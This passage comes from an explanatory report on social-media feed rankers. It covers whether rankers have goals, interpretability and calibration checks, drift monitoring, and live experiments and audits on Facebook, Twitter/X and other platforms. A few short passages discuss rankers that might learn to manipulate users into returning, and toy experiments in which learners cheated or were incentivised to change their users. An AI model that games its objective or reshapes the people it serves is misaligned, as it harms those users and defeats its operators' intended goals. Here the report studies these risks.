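Here $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward. The method compares the result with the probability of the same behaviour from a "device", which follows a fixed rule without optimising anything. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the wrong square was given a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised a single route and moved randomly elsewhere was given about 7%. The method is impractical in large environments, and deciding which possible goals to include is hard.

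The behavioural account has the advantage that researchers can apply it without inspecting the ranker. They can test whether "it promotes quarrels" predicts next week's feed better than other descriptions do. But many goals fit the same behaviour, and some of them are trivial. For example, "the click predictor wants clicks" predicts little more than "the software sorts posts by predicted clicks". It also wrongly suggests that the model could find ways to bring people back for more clicks.

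The representational account is more useful for predicting behavior in new conditions, because a system that chooses by an internal objective should keep doing so when its surroundings change. It is also harder to apply. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broad notion of internally represented goals, which includes learned reward models and less explicit representations that play a similar role. It points out that a planner with the wrong goal may produce worse outcomes when it has a better model of its environment. A recommender that misjudged what was good for people would likewise do more harm if it became better at predicting their reactions.

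Looking inside a network may not settle whether it has a goal, because the answer can depend on how "goal" is defined. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that their language model does not have a goal if a goal must be a single representation that stays active throughout a task. The model does have one under Fodor's account, which requires only that the goal be explicitly represented whenever it affects behaviour. A recommender that used a language model to follow a typed request for more gardening posts might have a goal in the same limited sense, though the goal would have come from the user.

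The choice of account matters most for the reinforcement learner. If it kept finding new ways to bring people back as conditions changed, we could attribute that goal to it under the behavioural account without inspecting its network. Under the representational account, we could not do so until someone found a representation of return visits that the network used to choose posts. The click predictor has no goal under the representational account, and describing its behaviour as goal-directed adds little. The platform has a goal under both accounts, if we count what its staff believe and write down as its representations.

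There is therefore a good case that today's typical ranker only predicts engagement, and that the organisation does the optimising. Like the bottle cap, the predictor is the product of someone else's search. The same comment predictor could be used to promote arguments, to hide them, or to warn moderators where they were about to start. People decide whether to give its output a positive or negative weight and which launches count as successes, and they can change either decision.

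This division of labour may not last. Instagram already uses automatic search to tune some of its weights, and in Kuaishou's OneRec a network learned to combine predictions into one score. A system trained directly on long-term retention would take over more of the decisions that engineers make now.

An organisation can also select for effects that nobody in it intends. Its launch tests could come to favour rankers that make people more habitual users, even if that aim is not represented in the ranker or in any employee's plans. In Krueger and colleagues' toy experiments, copying similarly favoured learners that cheated.

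## Inspecting a model before and after launch

Engineers at a platform can examine the trained network and the log it learned from, but outsiders usually cannot. If the engineers suspect that a survey model relies on a newspaper's blue banner, they can test this on old impressions before any gossip site copies the banner. They repeat some checks after launch because the inputs, the users and the model keep changing.

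### Which inputs a model relies on

To measure permutation importance, an engineer records a model's loss on held-out impressions, shuffles one input so that each impression gets another's value, and records the loss again. The more the loss rises, the more the model relies on that input.

Shuffling one input at a time can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Take the earlier model $p = 0.01 + af + bg$, where close friends' posts always appeared in small groups, and let $a = b = 0.02$. If the engineer shuffles only $f$, the predictions that change move by two percentage points, because $g$ still contributes the other two. If she shuffles $f$ and $g$ together, the predictions that change move by four. Measured by squared error, each input alone seems to matter only a quarter as much as the pair.

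Engineers can also delete an input and retrain the model. In the example of automatic feature selection, topic match and late-night use together reduced the loss by 0.013. Deleting only topic match would raise the loss by 0.001, and deleting only late-night use would raise it by 0.003. A team that looked at these results separately might decide that neither input mattered and delete both, which would raise the loss by 0.013. Testing related inputs as a group avoids this mistake, but the team has to know which ones are related.

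An input can also reduce a model's loss without changing the feed much. Knowing that Juan comments often may greatly improve a comment model's predictions, but it raises the prediction for all his candidate posts, so it may not change their order. Engineers can measure the effect on the feed more directly by shuffling an input and counting how many of the top ten posts change. That count doesn't show how people would respond to the new order, which engineers can only learn by removing the input in a live test.

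### Explaining one prediction

Attribution methods divide a single prediction among its inputs. One popular method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what several players earn together:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset of $F$ without input $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction given only the inputs in $S$. The formula averages the change $j$ makes to the prediction over every order in which the inputs could be added.

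For example, a model might predict a 1% chance of a comment given no information about a post, 3% given only that a friend wrote it, 2% given only that it is about politics, and 8% given both facts. Friendship adds two points if it is included first and six if it is included second, so its share is the average, four. Politics adds one or five, so its share is three. The shares add up to the full rise of seven points, but they don't show that four of those points come from the combination.

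The shares also depend on what the engineer compares the post with. If the comparison is a typical post by a friend, instead of a typical post by anyone, friendship gets little or no credit.

People often treat the attention weights of sequence models as an explanation. In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) discuss a well-known chart of these weights for a film recommender, which links films with shared features. They point out that attention can only pick out items already in the person's history. Large weights on Juan's old running videos wouldn't show whether the model was responding to running, to Saanvi or to the time of day.

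### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to give the model two inputs that differ in only one respect. An engineer could score the same post with and without the blue banner, or with the author's listed gender changed, and compare the predictions. This avoids most of the problems of the LinkedIn users' experiments, because the viewer, the time and the wording stay the same.

When an engineer tests a model by switching an author's gender, it is hard to decide what else should change. If the engineer switches only the gender field, the author's embedding still reflects years of responses from readers who knew her gender. If the score stays the same, that shows the model ignores the field, but it may still favour men through the embedding. There is no obvious way to work out what her embedding would have been if she had been a man.

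Engineers can't test some models by softening a post's wording and scoring it again. X's ranker, for example, works from scrambled ID numbers rather than the post's wording, and a different ID would stand for a different post with its own history.

### Attributes the model was never given

To find out whether an embedding contains information about gender, engineers can train a probe, a small model that tries to predict gender from the embedding alone. They then test the probe on users it was not trained on. If 55% of users are women, a probe could be right 55% of the time by always guessing "woman", so only a clearly higher score counts as evidence. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a simple probe can miss information that the full network can use.

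A successful probe shows that the embedding contains information about gender, but the ranker might not use it. To find out, engineers can change the embedding in the direction that the probe associates with gender and see whether the ranking changes, much as researchers edited the Sokoban network's plans. Engineers also need people's true genders to train the probe, and someone has to think to look for gender.

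### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody has listed in advance. An embedding of 64 numbers can represent many more than 64 concepts if each concept is spread over several numbers. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes single numbers hard to interpret. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) presents sparsity as a way to reduce the problem.

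The autoencoder is a small network that turns an embedding $x$ into a longer list $h$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x = W'h+b',\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding $\hat x$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it also penalises active entries. Researchers then look at which items activate an entry and try to name what those items have in common.

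Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on a public set of film ratings. The transformer's input included who had watched which films, but not the films' genres. The autoencoder had 2,048 entries, about 102 of them active at a time. For each genre, they found the entry that matched it best. The correlation was 0.708 for horror, 0.290 for crime and 0.438 on average. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that an entry accounts for, about half for horror and 8% for crime. The recommender had therefore learned something close to "horror" without genre labels, but for many genres no single entry was a good match.

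Shorter descriptions are less accurate. When Klenitskiy and colleagues put the rebuilt numbers back into the recommender, a standard measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.100 to 0.098. With a higher $\lambda$, which left about nine entries active, the measure fell to 0.087.

Wang and colleagues tested four recommenders, two of them sequence models, on public data about groceries, films, music and local businesses. Their autoencoders had 1,024 entries and allowed eight to be active at once. They gave a language model five items that strongly activated an entry, and it described what the items shared, such as being gluten-free baking mixes or Korean pop. To check the description, they had the language model use it to predict whether the entry would be active in each of ten new cases. The entry was active in half of them.

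This produced between 672 and 1,024 distinct descriptions, depending on the recommender and the data, and 63 to 227 of them were right in at least 80% of cases. If every case were decided by a coin toss, about 55 in 1,000 descriptions would reach that threshold, so all the results beat chance, some by a modest margin. Three experts rated 100 of the passing descriptions at 3.89 out of 4 for relevance, but they did not rate the majority that failed.

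The strongest evidence comes from changing the entries. Wang and colleagues multiplied an entry's activity by −10 or +10 and counted how often its concept appeared in the top ten recommendations:

| Data | Activity × −10 | Unchanged | Activity × +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| Films | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| Music | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

Unrelated concepts changed by half a percentage point or less, so many of these entries affect the recommendations as their descriptions suggest. But when the rebuilt numbers replaced the original ones, ranking quality for one music recommender fell by 24%. The autoencoder had evidently left out information that mattered to the ranking, and an engineer who studied only its entries would miss it.

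These models are much smaller than a large platform's ranker. Films also come with genre labels to check against, but no such list exists for the ways a post can provoke people. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) comes closer to a platform's concerns by applying a sparse autoencoder to popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend what is already popular.

### Calibration by slice

Engineers can find some faults without looking inside the network, by comparing its predictions with what happened. Instagram's engineers already track overall calibration, but an average over all posts can hide errors that cancel out. Consider a comment model with these results:

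| Slice | Share of views | Predicted to draw a comment | Observed | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 90% | 4% | 4.5% | 0.89 |
| Inflammatory posts | 10% | 14% | 9.5% | 1.47 |
| All posts | 100% | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |

The model passes the overall check, but it overestimates the chance of a comment on inflammatory posts by almost half and slightly underestimates it on calm ones. Inflammatory posts are actually 5 percentage points more likely to get a comment, while the model predicts a gap of 10. If comments have a weight of 1, a calm post that gets 0.07 more from its other predictions should rank above an inflammatory one, but it ranks below.

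The result also depends on how engineers measure the error. If they multiply each slice's error by its share of views, both slices come to 0.45 points, because 0.5 × 90% and 4.5 × 10% are equal. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that this weighting can hide large errors in small groups, and also reports a measure that divides by group size. For the inflammatory slice, dividing 0.45 by 10% gives the original 4.5-point error.

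Small slices are also noisy. With 10,000 inflammatory views, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so an error of 4.5 points is unmistakable. With 100 views, the standard error is about 3 points, and the same error could well be due to chance. A team that checks 1,000 slices at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms. The team also has to decide which posts are inflammatory, usually with another model that makes its own mistakes.

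Meta has published a method that automatically searches for groups on which a model is badly calibrated. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCGrad* that engineers often struggle to specify which groups to check. With MCGrad, they list only the relevant features, such as age and country. The method then uses decision trees to find combinations of these features and the model's own predictions for which the predictions are wrong, and corrects those predictions. Because correcting one group can cause errors in another, the process repeats until the loss on held-out data stops improving.

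In live A/B tests of 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than the existing correction, Platt scaling, on 24. Platt scaling applies one curve to all predictions, so it makes the same correction to a calm post and an inflammatory post if both have a prediction of 14%. On a second Meta platform, MCGrad reduced calibration error for 86% of 120 models in offline evaluations. Tax and colleagues say these models serve live traffic but don't say whether they rank feeds. The method would still suit a model that predicts comments or clicks.

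It could fix the example only if the features it searched included some sign that a post was inflammatory. Even then, the corrected model would predict comments on 9.5% of inflammatory posts and 4.5% of calm ones, so the feed would still promote inflammatory posts for their real advantage in comments.

### Monitoring after launch

A model that passed every check in March can fail in June because its inputs have changed. To detect input drift, engineers compare the current distribution of each input with its distribution in the training data. A common measure is the population stability index,

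$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of training cases in category $i$ and $q_i$ the current share. If a bedtime reminder cuts late-night views from 20% to 4%, the index is 0.29, and many teams treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

An alarm like this doesn't show whether the change is harmful or whether the feed caused it. The index also stays at zero if the inputs look the same but people respond to them differently. A team that retrains daily and compares each day with the one before may never see an alarm, even if the inputs change a lot over a year.

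Live inputs can also differ from the training data because of a mistake. Suppose the training software counts how often Juan scrolled past a friend's posts over a full seven days, but the live service leaves out the last few hours. The model then gets a count that means something slightly different from the one it learned from. Engineers can catch this by saving the inputs the live service used, recalculating them with the training software and comparing the two. This won't reveal an error that both programs share.

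Such mistakes are common enough to show up in Meta's results. When Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that MCGrad had made worse, they mostly found errors in how engineers had set up the data. In some cases the training and test sets clearly came from different populations.

Entanglement is harder to monitor. A model learns how to use each input given all the others, so changing one input can change how it uses the rest. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this with the phrase "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

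In the model with friends and groups, for example, suppose that training gave all the weight to close friendship, so a stranger's post in a small group gets a prediction of 1%. Engineers then adopt a looser definition of a close friend, which predicts comments less well. When they retrain the model, it shifts weight to the small-group input, and the prediction for the stranger's post may rise towards 5%. The group input and its distribution have not changed, so a drift monitor would not flag it.

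Sub-models can also become entangled through the value formula. In the earlier example, a team that noticed too many inflammatory posts might have halved the weight on comments, bringing those posts' advantage back from 10 points to 5. If another team later corrects the comment model, the advantage falls to 2.5, which is too low even though each repair was reasonable on its own.

### What Facebook's staff could see

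Facebook once had an internal tool called "Understand This Post's Ranking" that helped employees see why a post ranked where it did. Cameron and colleagues list a leaked note, titled "How I Miss Thee!", in which an employee laments the tool's loss. Their one-line description does not cover why the tool disappeared or whether anything replaced it. It does suggest that employees could not easily explain a single post's position without it.

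Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* (2021) quotes an internal report from October 2019 in which an employee worried that the feed was "becoming an arms race", with different teams writing conflicting code. According to the report, even a 90% demotion of harmful content might not be enough, because other algorithms amplified some posts hundreds of times. A post amplified 300 times would still have 30 times its normal reach after the demotion.

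A departing member of the same team wrote that "harms fester in unwatched interactions" between parts of the platform, according to BloombergQuint's *How Facebook Algorithms Can Fight Over Your Feed*. Employees also complained that nobody had a central vision of what users should experience. These remarks describe entanglement across a whole company, where each team could test its own model but no team was responsible for the combinations that caused trouble.

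Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the September 2020 note behind Gizmodo's *Facebook ranking ‘too complex’ to be understood*, an employee wrote that users did not understand the idea of demotion however the company explained it. The headline, though, seems to be about the whole ranking system. A former employee told Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most of the leaked documents are posts and comment threads, and that anyone at Facebook could write one without knowing much about the subject.

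The leaked list also includes documents on how to measure the effect of demotions and the collateral damage they cause. The staff seem to have understood individual changes fairly well, often through experiments, but to have had much more trouble explaining the system as a whole. In public, Lada and colleagues called it "incredibly complex, with many layers".

### "Why am I seeing this post?"

Users get a simpler explanation from a menu option on Facebook posts, announced in *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019). It was the company's first attempt to build information about ranking into the app. According to CDRinfo, the option shows people how often they interact with posts from that friend, Page or group, how often they interact with that type of post, and how popular the source's posts are. It also has shortcuts to controls such as "Unfollow".

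These facts can be true without explaining much. If Juan asks why he is seeing an article about a school closure, he may learn that he often comments on posts from that Page, but the same could be true of 20 posts that ranked below it. A real explanation would compare the article with one of those posts. He might learn that the article ranked higher because his predicted chance of commenting on it was 3%, against 1% for the other post, and comments carried a large weight.

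Meta describes the feature cautiously. When the company extended it to short videos, Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* that people could see how their activity "may have informed" the models. He also said Meta could not safely disclose everything, because people might use details about harmful-content signals to get around its defences. That is a fair reason to keep some signals secret, but it doesn't explain why users can't see the weight on a comment.

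Meta also publishes the types of signal behind Facebook's feed and how frequently the ranking process uses them. Frequency is a poor guide to influence, since a model may use an input for every post even if that input hardly changes its prediction. Meta says its models, predictions and input signals change frequently, so a published list can soon be out of date. The explanations are useful for finding the right control, but they would not help a user or a researcher discover that a model had learned a shortcut.

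### Which failures the checks can find

A team that finds its feed full of quarrels and runs all of these checks has a good chance of finding the cause if it is a shortcut. Paired inputs might show that one loaded phrase raises a post's score, and slice calibration might show that posts with the phrase draw fewer comments than predicted. But someone has to suspect the phrase or include it among the features to search. A shortcut that still predicts comments accurately throughout the log will also pass any calibration test on that log.

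If the cause is a wrong target, the model may pass every check, because the checks all use recorded comments as the correct answer. The team would need evidence from outside the comment log, such as survey answers. If people called 50% of calm posts worth their time and only 20% of inflammatory ones, but the model predicted more comments on the inflammatory ones, the team could see that ranking by predicted comments favors posts people value less.

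A goal inside the network would be much harder to detect. Probes and sparse autoencoders could in principle find a representation of whether Juan will return next month, and engineers could edit it to see whether the choice of posts changed. The recommender studies looked for properties of items, such as genres, foods and musicians. Finding such a property doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal. Failing to find a goal would also prove little as long as the autoencoder leaves out part of what the model uses.

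Checks on a single version of the model also cannot show that it has changed its users. Drift monitors would detect more comments on quarrels, but the cause could be an election, a new group of users or the feed. Unit tests like those of Krueger and colleagues can show, in a toy environment, whether a training method responds to an incentive to change users. To find out whether this ranker has made its users more quarrelsome, the team would have to compare them with similar people who used a different feed over the same period.

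## Experiments and audits on live platforms

The simplest way to compare similar people on different feeds is a removal test. This is a kind of A/B test in which engineers switch off one feature, sub-model or weight for a random group of users. If they set the weight on comments to zero for 1% of users, and those users see 30% fewer quarrels than a control group, then the weight caused the difference, unless it arose by chance. The test also shows whether people open the app more or less often after the change.

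### Guardrails and holdouts

During a test, engineers also watch guardrail metrics for signs of harm. These can include survey answers, reports from users and the share of people who stop using the app.

A guardrail can miss harm because of the metric it uses. In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, Naomi Shiffman, a fellow of the Integrity Institute, distinguishes the prevalence of harmful content (its share of all views) from its concentration (how many people see one, two or more harmful posts in a given period). Suppose that 10,000 people view 100 posts each, and that 1,000 of the million views are of posts about self-harm. The prevalence is 0.1% whether 1,000 people see one such post each or ten people see 100 each. A guardrail based on prevalence would therefore not detect a change from the first pattern to the second.

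Small losses can also build up. Suppose a test can reliably detect only falls of at least 0.5 percentage points in the share of posts that people call worth their time. If ten launches in a year each lower the share by 0.3 points, all ten may pass, and by December the share has fallen by 3 points. A holdout would reveal this, because if the platform had kept 1% of users on January's ranking, the share would now be 3 points higher among them than among everyone else. Holdouts are the most direct way to measure objective drift, as long as the company compares the groups on something besides engagement. However, they are expensive, because engineers have to keep old models running. And if more people leave one group than the other, those who remain are no longer comparable.

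Twitter has kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed since it introduced ranking in 2016, according to the essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023). The essay puts the typical long-term gain from engagement ranking at 1% to 9% more daily users and at least 10% more time spent. These results are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking increases clicks in the short term but drives users away in the long term. But the experiments compared engagement ranking with no ranking, so they don't show that engagement is the best thing to rank by.

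A team that finds harm must still get its fix launched and keep it in place. Companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Shiffman says that after staff make a change that lowers engagement, they must keep the rest of the company from accidentally undoing it.

### The "Big Levers" plan

In a leaked plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook employees designed a removal test around a suspected harm. A team working on societal violence wanted to know which of three changes would most reduce inflammatory posts in a crisis. The test would include 4% of users in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. For one month, 3% of users would be split among three test groups and 1% would be in a control group.

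One test group would get a "reshare speed limit", which slows posts that are moving quickly down a chain of reshares. Another would see fewer posts that had already been through two or more reshares. For the last group, Facebook would rank all posts without downstream MSI, its prediction of what other people would do after a post was passed on. It had already done this for civic and health posts, but the classifier for civic posts missed many of them in these countries.

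None of the three changes requires software to assess a post's content. The team saw this as an advantage because fact-checkers and classifiers covered these countries poorly, and because a general change to how posts spread would be easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content" and core growth metrics, including MSI and the number of sessions, so it could estimate how much engagement would fall with each reduction in harm. This mattered because Zuckerberg had said he would not launch a wider change that materially lowered MSI. Random assignment would also keep the comparison valid if violence broke out during the month, since the news would reach all four groups. Counting inflammatory posts would have been harder, because the team would presumably have needed human raters or the same weak classifiers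 that the changes were meant to replace.

In the comments on the leaked document, a colleague pointed out that the evidence linking long reshare chains to harm came from the United States. The reply was that Facebook had already demoted such posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and seen inflammatory content fall, and that the experiment would provide more robust data. The document is a plan and contains no results, so it does not show which change worked best.

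### Why short tests mislead

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if treating one group doesn't affect the other. On a social network it often does, as in tests of resharing. Suppose a rumour starts with 1,000 views and each view leads to 0.8 more on average, for a total of 5,000. A new rule removes a quarter of the onward views, so each view leads to 0.6 more. If everyone gets the rule, the total falls by half, to 2,500.

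Now suppose that only 1% of users get the rule. Without it, they would account for 50 of the 5,000 views, 10 from the rumour's start and 40 from people passing it on. The rule removes a quarter of the 40, so 40 of the 50 views remain. The test shows a 20% fall, although a full launch would produce a 50% fall, because everyone outside the test is still passing the rumour on at the old rate.

Novelty causes a different error. People may try a new feature because it is new, or use the app less for a week because they can't find things. If a change raises time spent by 2% in the first week and 0.5% in the sixth, a one-week test exaggerates its lasting effect. Engineers can run the test longer and check whether the effect has settled.

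Running a test for longer does not show how producers would respond to a new ranking, because they have little reason to adapt to one that few people use. Suppose a publisher's divisive posts reach 100,000 people and its calm ones 60,000, and a new ranking would reverse those numbers. During a test on 1% of users, the divisive posts still reach 99,600 people and the calm ones 60,400. The publisher will keep writing divisive posts until the company launches the change to everyone.

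*More on experimental equilibrium effects*, by a former employee of an unnamed social media company, describes an experiment in which the company switched ranking off for a small group of users for a few weeks. These users spent less time on the platform, scrolled past more posts and engaged less with meaningful content, and an internal report presented this as proof that ranking was good. The former employee argues that the experiment didn't prove this. When feeds are ranked, accounts can post as much as they like and rely on the ranker to pick out the best posts. Users who lose the ranker see everything these accounts post, but much of it might not exist if there had never been a ranker.

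The blog post does not measure how much less people would have posted, and the effect could be small. But the same objection applies to Twitter's chronological holdout, however long it runs, because the 1% of users in it read posts written for the other 99%. A platform could estimate the effect better by changing the ranking for whole countries, so that the change reached most of a producer's audience at once. It would then compare only a few dozen countries, though, instead of millions of people, and an election in one of them could distort the result.

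### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Outside researchers can compare a ranked feed with the posts people would have seen without ranking, though they can't switch off a sub-model. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports one such audit. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

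The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents.

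Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is good evidence that Twitter's feed was optimized for the wrong target, because the company's own tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed. It also suggests that the problem was mostly confined to politics.

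Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore have an unintended effect too, though a variation that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided most of it.

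Twenty tweets is a small pool, and a platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted, so the chronological feed was not a neutral baseline, and the audit may have underestimated the long-run effect.

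### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on experiments that changed people's feeds for about three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) summarises them. The results below are for Facebook.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Uncivil content fell by almost half, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds | None detected |
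| No reshared posts | Less political news, and the share from untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5% | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Exposure to these sources fell by about a third, along with uncivil content and misinformation | None detected |

*Ranking by engagement* reports that people with a chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms, 20% less on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Prithvi Iyer gives a fall of 73%, but this is probably a mix-up, because the same number appears in the summary of the reshare study, where the control group spent 73% more time than ordinary American users. The group without reshares spent 64% more, which implies that removing reshares reduced time spent by about 5%.

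The chronological feed had less incivility but more material from untrustworthy sources, probably because Facebook's ranking had both promoted posts that people would react to and demoted some low-quality sources. Switching off the whole ranker removed both effects, so the result is weak evidence about either one. The reshare study is easier to interpret because it removed only reshared posts.

Facebook advertised the study to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 agreed to take part. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence. There were some signs that people whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news, since resharing had also spread reliable reporting.

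Meta's role in the research has drawn some criticism. The company and the research organisation NORC collected the data, while the outside academics had final say over the text, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper from the same project. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. This means that Meta helped decide which questions the researchers studied, but it doesn't suggest that the results are wrong.

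### Switching X's algorithm on

An experiment on X may explain why switching a ranker off had so little effect on attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran it without the company's involvement and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had already been using the ranked feed and the rest had not, so the researchers could study the effects of both starting and stopping its use.

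The table shows the results for people who had used the chronological feed before.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
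| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change on any of these measures. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility towards the other party.

Up to 784 participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. The largest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

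Gauthier and colleagues think the effects lasted because people followed new accounts. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People still follow the accounts they found through the ranker after they turn it off. If this explanation is right, the Facebook experiments started too late, because their participants had already used a ranked feed for years.

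Here a ranker on a live platform changed its users in a way that affects what they see later. The change could be a side effect of promoting posts that drew many reactions, so it isn't evidence that the ranker favoured conservative activists because following them would make people more predictable or more active.

Another possible explanation for the one-way effect is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how they react to unfamiliar opinions. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not rule this out. The political effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. The researchers also had to rely on most participants to report whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

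### Re-ranking without the platform

A browser extension can also rearrange a feed before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment that used this method on X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average feed.

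After three days without changes, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer of the posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by 2.48 degrees. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment.

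Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any effect would be small, but their figures do not rule out a large one. The resharing rate was 0.46% when the extension demoted hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A real fall of 38% would concern a product team, and the sample was too small to tell whether this one was due to chance.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) gives a better estimate from a larger and longer experiment. Researchers used a browser extension to test five alternative rankers on desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit. One added news from credible sources. Another promoted "bridging" posts, which have qualities that help people get along across divides, and demoted toxic ones. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, out of 17,095 who installed it. By 10 January 2025,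 after about six months, 5,294 still had it.

Taken together, the rankers reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and the researchers don't know why. People also reported a slightly worse experience. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the rankers had not been through normal user testing and that more news about the other side may be unpleasant to read.

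The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker, because it would reach people's phones, affect their friends and give journalists and politicians a reason to post differently. These effects are plausible, but the experiment could not test any of them. Several members are now building a recommender for Bluesky, a smaller social network, where users will be able to choose such feeds.

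Researchers have also worked with Meta on an experiment closer to what a platform could deploy. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, which they wrote for WIRED, describes changing Facebook's ranking for volunteers so that it responds to the volunteers' feedback over several months. The experiment could show whether asking people what they want works better on a live feed than inferring it from their clicks. The project does not appear to have published results.

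### Exposure and attitudes

The null results on attitudes are compatible with the clear effects on what people see. They make it unlikely that these particular changes have large effects on polarisation within a few months. They don't rule out smaller effects, effects that built up before the experiments began, or effects on what publishers and parties post, which would reach the treatment and control groups alike.

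Results also depend on which attitude a study measures. Hostility towards the other party is hard to shift, and the chronological feeds at Meta and X did not measurably change it. Filtering specifically for hostile posts changed it by a degree or two. Opinions about current events, such as the investigations into Trump, changed more easily on X, perhaps because people had held them for less time.

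The audit of Twitter is more direct evidence of an unintended objective than any of the studies of polarisation, even though it lasted only two weeks and changed nobody's feed. If a company wants people to see posts they value, its ranker fails when it selects political posts that people say they don't want, whether or not those posts change their opinions.

### What an audit of outputs can establish

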